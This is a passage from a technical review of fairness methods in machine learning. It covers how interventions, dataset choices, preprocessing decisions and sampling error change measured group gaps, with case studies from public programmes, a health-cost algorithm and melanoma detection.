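Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The plain version had the smallest difference in positive rates, but on the test data it had a much larger gap than ordinary training in how often each group's predictions turned out right (0.221 against 0.061, in the paper's units). The test set has 1,792 people, so an error rate near 21% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the first three rows are too close to rank by error. Limiting loss did not bring positive rates close together, so a developer who wants equal positive rates should not expect to get them by equalising loss. The benchmark contains no output-stage method, so it neither supports nor contradicts Cruz and Hardt.

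*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares all three places to intervene, using training data that are deliberately distorted. An organisation that cannot share personal records may publish synthetic ones instead. Differential privacy adds enough random noise when generating them that the result barely depends on any one person's record, but this noise can widen gaps between groups.

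One study trained three kinds of model on original and synthetic versions of the Adult, COMPAS and Utah census data and on a simulated dataset, at several levels of privacy. The output-stage methods gave the most stable trade-offs, and two of them were often on or near the frontier. One changes decisions separately for each group to equalise error rates. The other, reject option classification, changes decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. Reweighing reduced gaps reliably but often lowered accuracy. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of a model without a fairness method but reduced the gaps less.

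This extends the case for adjusting model outputs to datasets that are noisier and much smaller than the national census files, with 5,050 to 47,621 people each. Unlike the unprocessing test, Angelozzi and Arcolezi's study did not search for the strongest base model and then compare everything else with it.

Group thresholds can also fail when a developer applies them carelessly. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran a popular thresholding tool meant to produce demographic parity on eight evaluations from seven independent data sources. In the 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, the tool narrowed it in nine and widened it in five. Two checks reversed all five increases. The table shows three of these increases, along with a similar failure on a medical survey that started with a smaller gap.

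| Data and model | Gap before and after | Check | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | Leave out groups under 30 people | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | Leave out groups under 30 people | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| Students' marks, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | Set thresholds on held-out data | 0.235 → 0.007 |
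| Medical survey, random forest | 0.089 → 0.253 | Set thresholds on held-out data | 0.086 → 0.037 |

The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a decision about one person could determine the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The random forests failed instead because they had fit their training records almost perfectly. Their scores were far more confident on those records than on new ones, so thresholds chosen on the training records did not work on new records. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by using only large groups and choosing thresholds on validation data.

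Narla also found that thresholds widened the gap in three of four cases where it was already below 0.05, and advises developers to check the initial gap before intervening. The evidence for this is weaker. In one of the three cases, the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. In another, a model that predicts defaults on farm loans, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031, but the predicted default rate also rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business. An increase that large in the rates can easily triple a gap measured in percentage points.

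The rates rose because the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while the ordinary models used the default threshold. Narla acknowledges that the comparison changed two things at once and that the study lacked an ordinary model tuned for balanced accuracy. This is another case of unequal base models, and unprocessing with balanced accuracy as the goal would have corrected it. The same problem affects the study's estimates of lost accuracy. On law school data, thresholds closed the gap almost completely for three models, but accuracy fell by 0.159 for gradient boosting, 0.148 for logistic regression and 0.010 for the random forest. These figures do not show how much of each loss came from the parity requirement.

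### Images, text and more than two outcomes

Cruz and Hardt left images and text for later work, but indirect evidence suggests that training-stage methods have little advantage there either. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit for tables, images and text, cites a medical imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues in which the best training-stage methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. Large networks can classify their training images almost perfectly, which leaves training error rates close to zero in every group. A rule that equalises those rates then has nothing to correct, even if the groups' error rates differ on new images. The toolkit avoids this problem by enforcing fairness on validation data.

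*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examines where these differences arise, using 13 public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a classifier) and one decision threshold for all patients. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings. This happens when a model gives one group lower scores overall, and a hospital can correct it without retraining by using a separate threshold for that group. If the model cannot tell a group's healthy and ill patients apart, the hospital needs a better model instead. The study did not compare fairness methods, so it shows that separate thresholds could help with medical images but not that they work better than the alternatives.

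Fairness methods can also be applied both during and after training. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) covers predictions with several possible outcomes, such as bands of exam results. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with a fairness method until its fairness gap fell below a preset level, then adjusted its outputs. On census income data and ENEM, a dataset from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, this combination sometimes did slightly better than either method alone, but it generally performed between the two. The researchers could not test it on images because it is difficult to give an image model each person's sensitive attribute as an input.

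## How datasets, data preparation and random variation change the result

Two research teams can test the same fairness methods and rank them differently because they chose different datasets, prepared the same dataset differently or used different random splits of the data. If these choices alone can change a fairness gap by five points, a method with a two-point advantage over another may not be better.

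### The datasets researchers rely on

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article. The most used were Adult income (118 articles), COMPAS (81), German Credit (35), Communities and Crime (26), Bank Marketing (19) and Law School (17).

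Researchers still rely on the same few datasets. In their 2026 review of methods that combine group and individual fairness, Benítez-Peña and colleagues list 16 works, of which nine used Adult, nine used German Credit and eight used COMPAS. They say each dataset appears in about 20% of studies, but that figure matches its share of all dataset uses.

Fabris and colleagues attribute the popularity of the three datasets to a few influential early papers. Later researchers used the same datasets so that they could compare results. The datasets also record sensitive attributes, and their base rates differ between groups, which makes a trade-off more likely to appear.

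The commonly used datasets also limit which groups researchers study. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments from 142 publications, which used 36 tabular datasets in total. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used that information as a sensitive attribute.

### What is wrong with the three main datasets

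The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Fabris and colleagues call this task contrived and the cut-off arbitrary and high. They cite a 2021 study by Ding and colleagues, which found that accuracy and fairness on these data are very sensitive to the cut-off.

The income cut-off that defines a high earner can change the measured fairness gap. Suppose men's incomes follow a bell curve around 40,000 dollars and women's around 30,000, both with a standard deviation of 15,000. At a cut-off of 50,000, 25% of men and 9% of women count as high earners. At 35,000, the figures are 63% and 37%. The difference in base rates grows from 16 to 26 percentage points, and a model that predicts perfectly has a demographic parity gap of the same size. About 7% of records in the Adult dataset have missing values, so researchers must decide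 whether to drop those people. Ding and colleagues published newer census tasks to replace Adult.

COMPAS records whether the police rearrested someone, not whether the person reoffended. Bao and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that biased policing can distort both this outcome and the criminal histories that models use to predict it. They advise researchers not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods. Its compilers also introduced errors by matching records from several offices by name and date of birth. Researchers have no complete standard procedure for cleaning the data, so studies that use COMPAS may analyse different people. For example, Kallus and Zhou used 6,167 records, while Oldfield and colleagues used 5,278.

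German Credit covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It leaves out applicants the bank refused, and its compilers deliberately included extra defaulters. In 2019 Grömping found serious errors in the documentation. The code for foreign workers was reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. One code for marital status and sex covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data. Researchers nevertheless continued to publish results on fairness between men and women in German Credit. Fabris and colleagues consider such results noisy at best.

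The dataset is also very small for this purpose. If a researcher keeps 20% of it for testing, a group that makes up a quarter of the borrowers has about 50 people in the test set, counting repayers and defaulters together.

### FairGround: seven methods on 44 datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods keep the same ranking across datasets. They built FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with a standard procedure for loading, preparing and splitting each one. The datasets range from 118 rows to more than 3.2 million. Pairing each dataset with its sensitive attributes, alone or combined, produced 136 scenarios.

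In each of 136 scenarios, the study trained an ordinary logistic regression and seven fairness methods on five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. Two of the methods alter the data (Learned Fair Representations and Disparate Impact Remover), four change how the model is trained (adversarial debiasing, grid search, GerryFair and a "meta-algorithm") and one adjusts the outputs. Some methods accept only two groups, so the standard procedure reduces each sensitive attribute to a majority and a minority group.

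The paper measures balanced accuracy, F1, the gap in positive rates and the gap in true positive rates. It calls the last measure "equalized odds difference", although the formula leaves out false positive rates. For every fair model, it calculates how much each score differs from that of the ordinary logistic regression.

Many of these changes were 0.01 or less, so in those cases the method made almost no difference. Where the changes were larger, a narrower gap usually came with lower accuracy. Learned Fair Representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their rankings varied considerably between scenarios and no method was consistently best. Learned Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

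The choice of datasets could also affect which methods looked worthless. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never had the best result on either fairness gap, but across the whole collection each method came first at least once. Some of those wins are probably luck, since some method has to come first in each scenario even if all are equally good.

To find out which dataset properties affect the results, the researchers trained a random forest for each method to predict its effect from those properties. How well another model could predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns, measured by AUC, mattered for every method. A plausible reason is that an ordinary model can treat groups differently without seeing the attribute if the other columns reveal it, which gives a fairness method something to correct. The difference in base rates mattered a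 lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less on how predictable the attribute was and more on structural features, such as the share of yes/no columns.

This is the broadest test of the standard methods so far, but many of its datasets come from the same sources. FairGround counts four versions of Bank Marketing, four of German Credit and three of COMPAS as separate datasets. Counting each group of versions once, and the ten census files as one, leaves 22 sources. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

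FairGround's comparison of method types also has two weaknesses. Only the methods that act on data or outputs used logistic regression as their base model, so differences between base models may affect the rankings, as Cruz and Hardt warned. The text describes the output-stage method as group thresholds, but a table of winners lists it as calibrated equalized odds, a different adjustment. FairGround is therefore stronger evidence that rankings are unstable than that any particular kind of method is inferior.

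### How preparation changes a gap

Even on one dataset, a researcher makes many choices before calculating a fairness gap. Suppose a lender's test data contain 800 repayers in group A, 150 in group B and 10 in group C, and the model approves 720, 120 and 5 of them, respectively. The table shows how the gap in true positive rates depends on these choices.

| Choice | True positive rates | Largest gap |
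|---|---|---|
| Compare all three groups | 90%, 80%, 50% | 0.40 |
| Drop group C because it is small | 90%, 80% | 0.10 |
| Merge B and C into "other" | 90%, 78% | 0.12 |
| Compare all three, with a lower approval threshold | 95%, 90%, 70% | 0.25 |

The first three rows describe the same decisions. A common reason to drop or merge group C is that ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but doing so hides results for the group that the model may be serving worst.

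Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured the effect of such choices by running every combination of them. The task was to predict which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They varied nine choices, such as whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages and incomes into bands, which type of model to use, how to split the data and where to set the cut-off. Each had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations. They call this a multiverse analysis, after a method from psychology.

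The fairness gap for every model was the largest difference between any two racial groups in true or false positive rates. This gap ranged from 0 to 1 across the combinations. Most models had similar F1 scores, and the correlation between F1 and the gap was only 0.15.

The way of splitting the data accounted for 38% of the variation, the cut-off for 8%, and the interaction between them for 31%. Every other choice or combination accounted for less than 1%. Marking only the 10% of people with the lowest scores as uninsured produced the least fair models on average when the split kept the share of insured people equal in the training and test data, but the fairest models with every other way of splitting.

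The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. A group that small may have only one or two insured people in the test data, so its true positive rate can easily be 0 or 1. The splitting method probably matters so much because it determines which of these few people end up in the test set, so its effect on the measure does not show that the split makes a model fair or unfair. The researchers repeated the whole analysis with five random seeds and got similar results, which confirms that the measure is unstable but not that the models differ this much in how they treat people. With only large groups, the range would probably be much narrower.

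### Selective reporting

A developer can calculate the gap between groups in several ways and choose one after seeing the results. To measure how much this choice can change the gap, Simson and colleagues evaluated each of 61,440 models in 28 ways, without changing the models. They compared racial groups separately or white people against everyone else, included or excluded small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or citizens only.

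For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest gaps differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.64 under the main evaluation and 0 under another, with the same predictions in both. The paper calls picking the favourable figure "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. A developer can do this without falsifying anything, because each choice has precedents in published studies.

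The 94.5% figure describes what a determined developer could do, not the error in an honest audit. Few auditors, for example, would judge a national model by its results in San Francisco alone. The researchers included such options because similar shortcuts are common. They strongly discourage excluding groups from an evaluation.

Publishing the fairness gap under every reasonable evaluation is an effective defence against selective reporting, and it requires no retraining. Testing the training choices takes more computation, but a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important choices. An organisation that commissions a model can also set the groups, the population and the cut-off before the developer sees any results.

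Readers often cannot check these choices afterwards. Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments for the survey of data practices, and in 47 of them they could not make even an educated guess from the published information about which sensitive attributes the researchers had used.

### Models trained on resampled data

The same development choices can produce different models if the training data differ slightly. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied this by training 101 models for each task on bootstrapped (resampled) training data. They repeated the process on ten splits into training and test data.

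For each person, they calculated the probability that two of the models agree, which they call self-consistency. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict a positive outcome and $B_0$ predict a negative one, then

$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

If the 101 models split 51 to 50 on a person, self-consistency is about 0.5, so the prediction depends on which model the court or lender happens to use. A split of 87 to 14 gives 0.76. On the COMPAS data, with random forests, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

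As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose letting the models vote and making no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75. In their "simple" version, each voter is a single model. In the "super" version, each voter is an average of many models, so fewer people go without a prediction. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A false negative is a positive case that the model classifies as negative.

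| Data and model | Gap measured | Average of single models | Simple vote | Super vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | False negatives, men and women | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | False positives, white and non-white people | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| New York mortgages, random forest | False negatives, Hispanic and other applicants | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Cooper and colleagues found gaps close to zero on almost all of their tasks, and Adult was one of the two exceptions. Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, but these differences mostly cancelled out when averaged across models. The paper concludes that many published gaps are due to chance in a single training run, and that fairness methods often correct a problem that would not appear under more careful measurement.

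The warning about single models is well supported, but the evidence that the unfairness is absent is weaker. If one model puts group B nine points behind and another puts it five points ahead, the average gap is two points, but a lender that uses one of them still has a gap of nine or five points. Voting solves this only if the lender uses the vote, and someone must then decide the cases on which the models disagree. The simple vote would leave out almost half of the COMPAS test cases, and the gaps in the table do not cover them. On Adult, the error rate among the people left out was close to 40%. The COMPAS comparison also puts all non-white people in one group, which can hide differences among them.

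The false negative rates reported for Adult may also not match the paper's definition. The paper defines the rate as a share of positive cases and reports averages of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, while the models' overall error was 17%. If the models missed so few high earners, at least 13 of those 17 points would have to come from low earners labelled as high earners, which would be unusual for a standard model on data where most people have low incomes. The figures would be more typical as shares of everyone in each group. Since 11% of the women and 31% of the men are high earners, the models would then miss about 48% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men, a gap of 11 points that disadvantages women instead of men. Readers would need to recalculate the rates from the predictions before relying on the finding of near parity.

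### The sampling error of a gap

Even a single fixed model has an uncertain gap, because the test data are a sample. The precision of a gap in true positive rates depends mainly on the number of positives in the smaller group, as Roy and colleagues point out. If the two groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ positives, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}_A(1-\text{TPR}_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\text{TPR}_B(1-\text{TPR}_B)}{n_B}}.$$

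Suppose a lender approves 400 of 500 repayers in group A and 35 of 50 in group B. The gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}}=0.067.$$

The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the data are consistent with no gap and with a gap more than twice as large as the measured one. The next table keeps the same two rates and varies the number of repayers.

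| Repayers in group A | Repayers in group B | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.067 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0.065 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.037 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.027 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Collecting a hundred times as many records from group A barely helps. Rare positive cases limit the precision of AUC in the same way. If group B has 50 positives, one person changes its rate by 0.02, which is larger than many of the changes in FairGround.

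As with AUC, comparing more groups makes chance gaps larger. If five groups each have 50 positives and a true rate of 80%, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will average about 0.13, although the model treats all five alike.

Sampling error also affects which gaps an audit reports. Roy and colleagues compared groups of simulated patients defined by 15 characteristics, such as insurance and income. The size of a characteristic's gap was only moderately related to how often the gap was statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the data could reliably detect. An audit that lists only significant gaps will therefore tend to leave out small groups.

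### How much evidence a claim needs

The number of datasets, splits and intervals that a paper needs depends on what it claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model has a certain gap among these people | A test sample from that population, with an interval for the gap and the number of positives in each group |
| This method reduces the gap on this dataset | Both methods retrained on many of the same splits, with an interval for the difference between them |
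| This method is generally better | Many independent datasets, with the result for each |

To detect a difference between groups, a test set needs enough people from the smallest group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a true positive rate of 75% in one group and 80% in another, an auditor needs about 1,100 positives in each group. If only one person in ten is positive, the test data must include about 11,000 people from each group.

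Five splits give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With 30 splits, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3 times. But the splits reuse the same records, so they can show how sensitive a method is to the split but don't add data. A hundred splits of German Credit still contain only 1,000 borrowers. Researchers should also resample the people, using the same resampled sets for both methods they compare.

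The three usual datasets are not enough for the third claim. If two methods were equally good and each win were a coin toss, one of them would win on all three datasets a quarter of the time. The chance of one of them winning on all of six datasets is 3%, and on at least 15 of 20 it is 4%. These calculations count each source once, so three versions of COMPAS count as one dataset. FairGround includes a selection of 22 scenarios chosen because the methods' results on them differ widely, but three of the 22 use COMPAS and three use German Credit.

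A lender choosing a method for its own applicants can test the few methods it is able and allowed to use on its own past records, with the groups and cut-off fixed in advance. It doesn't need to know which method is best in general. If the intervals are too wide to tell the methods apart, it can choose the simplest one and collect more outcomes from its smallest group.

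## Studies of real decision systems

A lender can approve everyone whose score passes its threshold, but many public programmes have too little capacity to do the same. A mental health team with time to contact 100 people a month will contact 100, whatever their scores. Its capacity therefore sets the threshold and determines which accuracy measure and fairness gap matter.

### Accuracy with a fixed budget

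Suppose a programme can help $k$ people, and $P$ people in the population need help. If $TP$ of the people it selects need help, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{k}, \qquad \text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{P}=\text{precision}\times\frac{k}{P}.$$

Because the number of people selected, $k$, and the number of actual positives, $P$, are fixed, the model with the highest precision among those selected (precision in the top $k$) also has the highest true positive rate. AUC is less useful here because it also rewards correct ranking among people the programme will never reach.

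The budget also limits the true positive rate. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find 10,000 students at risk of dropping out, among about 300,000 in the state of San Salvador. If a quarter of the 300,000 drop out, even a perfect model would reach only 13% of the 75,000 dropouts. Most people in need go without help in every group, so the relevant comparison is how likely people in need are to be selected in each group.

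### Four public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four settings. Three came from their work with governments, and the fourth is a hypothetical support programme for DonorsChoose, a US website where teachers ask for donations.

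| Setting | Predicted outcome | Records | Base rate | Places | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | New jail booking within a year | 61,192 people | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 4,593 properties | 43% | 500 | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| School support, El Salvador | Not returning next year | 801,242 students | 25% | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
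| Classroom funding, DonorsChoose | Not fully funded in four months | 210,310 projects | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and other schools |

The researchers trained many kinds of model and chose among them by precision in the top $k$. Precision was about twice the base rate in three settings and more than four times in Johnson County. They measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

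To equalise the rates, they gave each group its own number of places:

1. Rank the people in each group by score.
2. For each position in a group's ranking, calculate the share of that group's positive cases found so far.
3. Merge the rankings in order of that share and take the first $k$ people.
4. Count each group's places and give it the same number in the next period.

Suppose group A's ranking, from the top, is + + − + − + and group B's is − + − +. The top three people in each group include half of that group's positive cases, so a programme with six places gives three to each group.

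The unadjusted models had large disparities in all four settings. In Johnson County, white people who later returned to jail were about 50% more likely to be selected than non-white people who did. In El Salvador, the disparity reached 250%. Adjusting the places greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. These results come from five to ten test periods per setting, each after the periods used to set the places.

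None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but there were too few periods to show that the loss is zero. The size of the change is more informative than the p-values. A change of one percentage point means five people on a list of 500 or 100 students on a list of 10,000, and whether that is negligible is a value judgement.

More complicated methods did no better. In Johnson County, the researchers trained a model with a fairness constraint and selected the 500 people with the highest scores. The selection was no more equal than with an unconstrained model, because the constraint does not guarantee equal rates at the cutoff set by the budget. Using the best model for each group worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, probably because the model chosen for a small group often performs better on past data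 than on new data.

### Why the loss was small

In theory, a single cutoff on the true probabilities finds the most people in need, so moving places between groups must find fewer. The size of the loss depends on how many people have probabilities near the cutoff. Let the cutoff be $t$, and suppose group $g$ has $d_g$ people per unit of probability around it. If the programme moves $m$ places from group A to group B, the people who lose places have an average probability of $t+m/(2d_A)$, and those who gain them have an average of $t-m/(2d_B)$. The expected number of people in need whom the programme finds falls by

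$$\frac{m^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{d_A}+\frac{1}{d_B}\right).$$

Suppose a county moves 60 of its 500 places from one group to another, and the cutoff is a 50% chance of being in need. If each group has 100 people in every ten-point band of probability near the cutoff, the people who lose places have a 53% chance on average and those who gain them have a 47% chance. The county finds 3.6 fewer people in need, and precision falls by 0.7 points. If each band has only 20 people, the averages are 65% and 35%, and precision falls by 3.6 points.

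The finding is therefore compatible with the theory, provided that many people have similar scores near the cutoff. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani similarly suggest that when a programme is small, positive cases are common just above and just below the cutoff, so the programme needs to move few places. They also suggest that their models predicted about equally well for each group, but they tested neither explanation. Imperfect scores may also have helped, since moving places to a group need not reduce accuracy if the model had underestimated that group's risk.

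The loss can be much larger when a model predicts one group less well. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that with a fixed budget, the loss from requiring equal opportunity has no upper limit. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 who need help, and a programme has 50 places. The model identifies exactly who needs help in group A, but assigns everyone in group B a 10% probability of needing it.

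| Rule | Places, A / B | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 50 / 0 | 50 |
| Demographic parity | 25 / 25 | 27.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 4.5 / 45.5 | 9.1 |

Under an equal opportunity requirement, nearly all the places go to the group the programme has the least information about, and the programme reaches fewer than a fifth as many people in need as it would without the requirement. If both groups have a base rate of $\pi$, the programme reaches $(1+\pi)/(2\pi)$ times as many people in need without the requirement as with it, and this ratio grows without limit as need becomes rarer.

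Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a looser criterion that counts, for each group, only the people a programme could reach if it spent its whole budget on that group. In the example, this is 50 people in group A and 5 in group B. Reaching an equal share of these people in each group means giving each group 25 places. They prove that the loss from using this criterion is always limited.

Johnson County was not an extreme case. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* that the ROC curves for white, Black and Hispanic people were similar at the top of the ranking, but that the model ranked Black people less accurately further down. A programme with many more than 500 places might therefore lose more precision.

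### Whether the outreach helped

A model that predicts who will return to jail does not necessarily identify people whom outreach can help, because those at highest risk might need more than a phone call and a visit. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Johnson County that enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020. Each month the county's outreach team received 100 names, 40 from the highest-risk tier, 40 from a middle tier and 20 from a low tier, without knowing each person's tier. A control group received only the usual services.

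Effects in the lower tiers were generally small or inconsistent. These are the results for the top tier:

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly increased the use of services, but its effect on jail bookings is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 5.1. The paper's text gives 1,009 people in the top tier, but its table lists 508, and only the smaller number fits the reported standard errors.

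The trial also shows how a model's accuracy can differ between past data and real use. On the last year of past data, 82 of the 100 highest-scoring people returned to jail, compared with 51% of the trial's top-tier control group. This drop does not show that the model had become worse, because the trial drew from a narrower population and limited how often it could select the same person, and the COVID-19 pandemic cut jail bookings by about 40%.

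The trial did not use the adjusted places, and it reports its effects by risk tier, not by race. Equal true positive rates would give people who return to jail the same chance of being contacted whatever their race, but the trial cannot show whether the contact helps each racial group equally.

### A health programme that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Unlike the Johnson County model, which predicted the outcome that the programme wanted to prevent, this tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. It did not use race as an input.

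The study examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was well calibrated for cost but underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure at the same score. This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less access to care or used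 less of it.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different label. The table shows what the highest-scoring 3% of patients in held-out data accounted for.

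| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Judged by total cost, these models show the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model that selected the most Black patients captured the least cost. The same model was the most accurate when judged by illness. Experiments with added label bias produce the same reversal, but here it comes from a label that developers had chosen for a working product.

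Doctors made the final decisions and corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They did this without adding a fairness requirement or using race as an input.

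Developers can test the choice of label before they build the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared the same three kinds of label on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and identified the least biased one.

A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but people who see doctors less often may also have fewer recorded diagnoses. The programme's selection rule is based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, which the study did not test.

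### AUC and calibration in skin cancer detection

The cost score was calibrated for the wrong outcome. A model can also predict the right outcome and rank every group well, yet give probabilities that are wrong for some patients. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the three best models from a 2020 contest to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, along with a simpler baseline. They used 10,982 images from the contest and 603 that a New York cancer centre had collected prospectively. The results for the winning model were:

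| Measure | Contest images | Clinic images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 261 | 95 |
| AUC, all patients | 0.949 | 0.850 |
| AUC, women / men | 0.946 / 0.951 | 0.804 / 0.865 |
| AUC, younger / older | 0.942 / 0.951 | 0.853 / 0.833 |
| Test statistic for overestimated risk | 127.3 | 9.3 |
| Test statistic for underestimated risk | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The cutoff between age groups is 50 for the contest images and 65 for the clinic images. The model's AUC was similar across the groups. The largest gap, between women and men at the clinic, was about the size of its standard error.

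The calibration test, which trains additional models to predict where the scores are wrong and then checks those predictions on other patients, gave a different result. The winning model both overestimated and underestimated risk on both sets of images, and mostly overestimated it on the contest images. Apart from the score itself, age was the characteristic most closely associated with the errors.

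Different base rates may explain the link between age and overestimation. In the contest images, 1.3% of lesions in patients under 50 were melanomas, against 3.4% in older patients. A model that gives similar-looking lesions the same score at any age will tend to overestimate risk for younger patients. One of the winner's component networks that used patient information showed no strong link of this kind on the contest images. The developers added images from earlier contests to make melanoma less rare in training, which probably raised scores overall.

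The test does not show how large the errors are. Dominique and colleagues set its tolerance to zero, so in a large sample even a trivial error can count as a failure. They also cite the model's many false positives as evidence that it overestimates risk, but they counted those at the threshold that catches 95% of melanomas. Lowering every score by the same proportion would lower that threshold too and leave the count unchanged. The counts do show that models with similar AUCs can differ widely in false positives. At that threshold, the winner, with an AUC of 0.949, raised 3,157 false alarms, while the third-placed model, with an AUC of 0.953, raised 2,294.

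The study provides little evidence about skin colour because the clinic's set had only 22 images from people with the fourth of six skin types on the standard scale, and none from people with the two darkest.

### Rare outcomes in hospitals

Ventura and colleagues trained a kidney therapy model that had a high AUC but missed most of the COVID-19 patients who needed treatment. They also trained a model to predict death. The last three rows of the table give both models' results as numbers per 1,000 patients.

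| | Kidney replacement therapy | Death |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| Patients with the outcome, per 1,000 | 95 | 180 |
| Patients flagged, per 1,000 | 64 | 178 |
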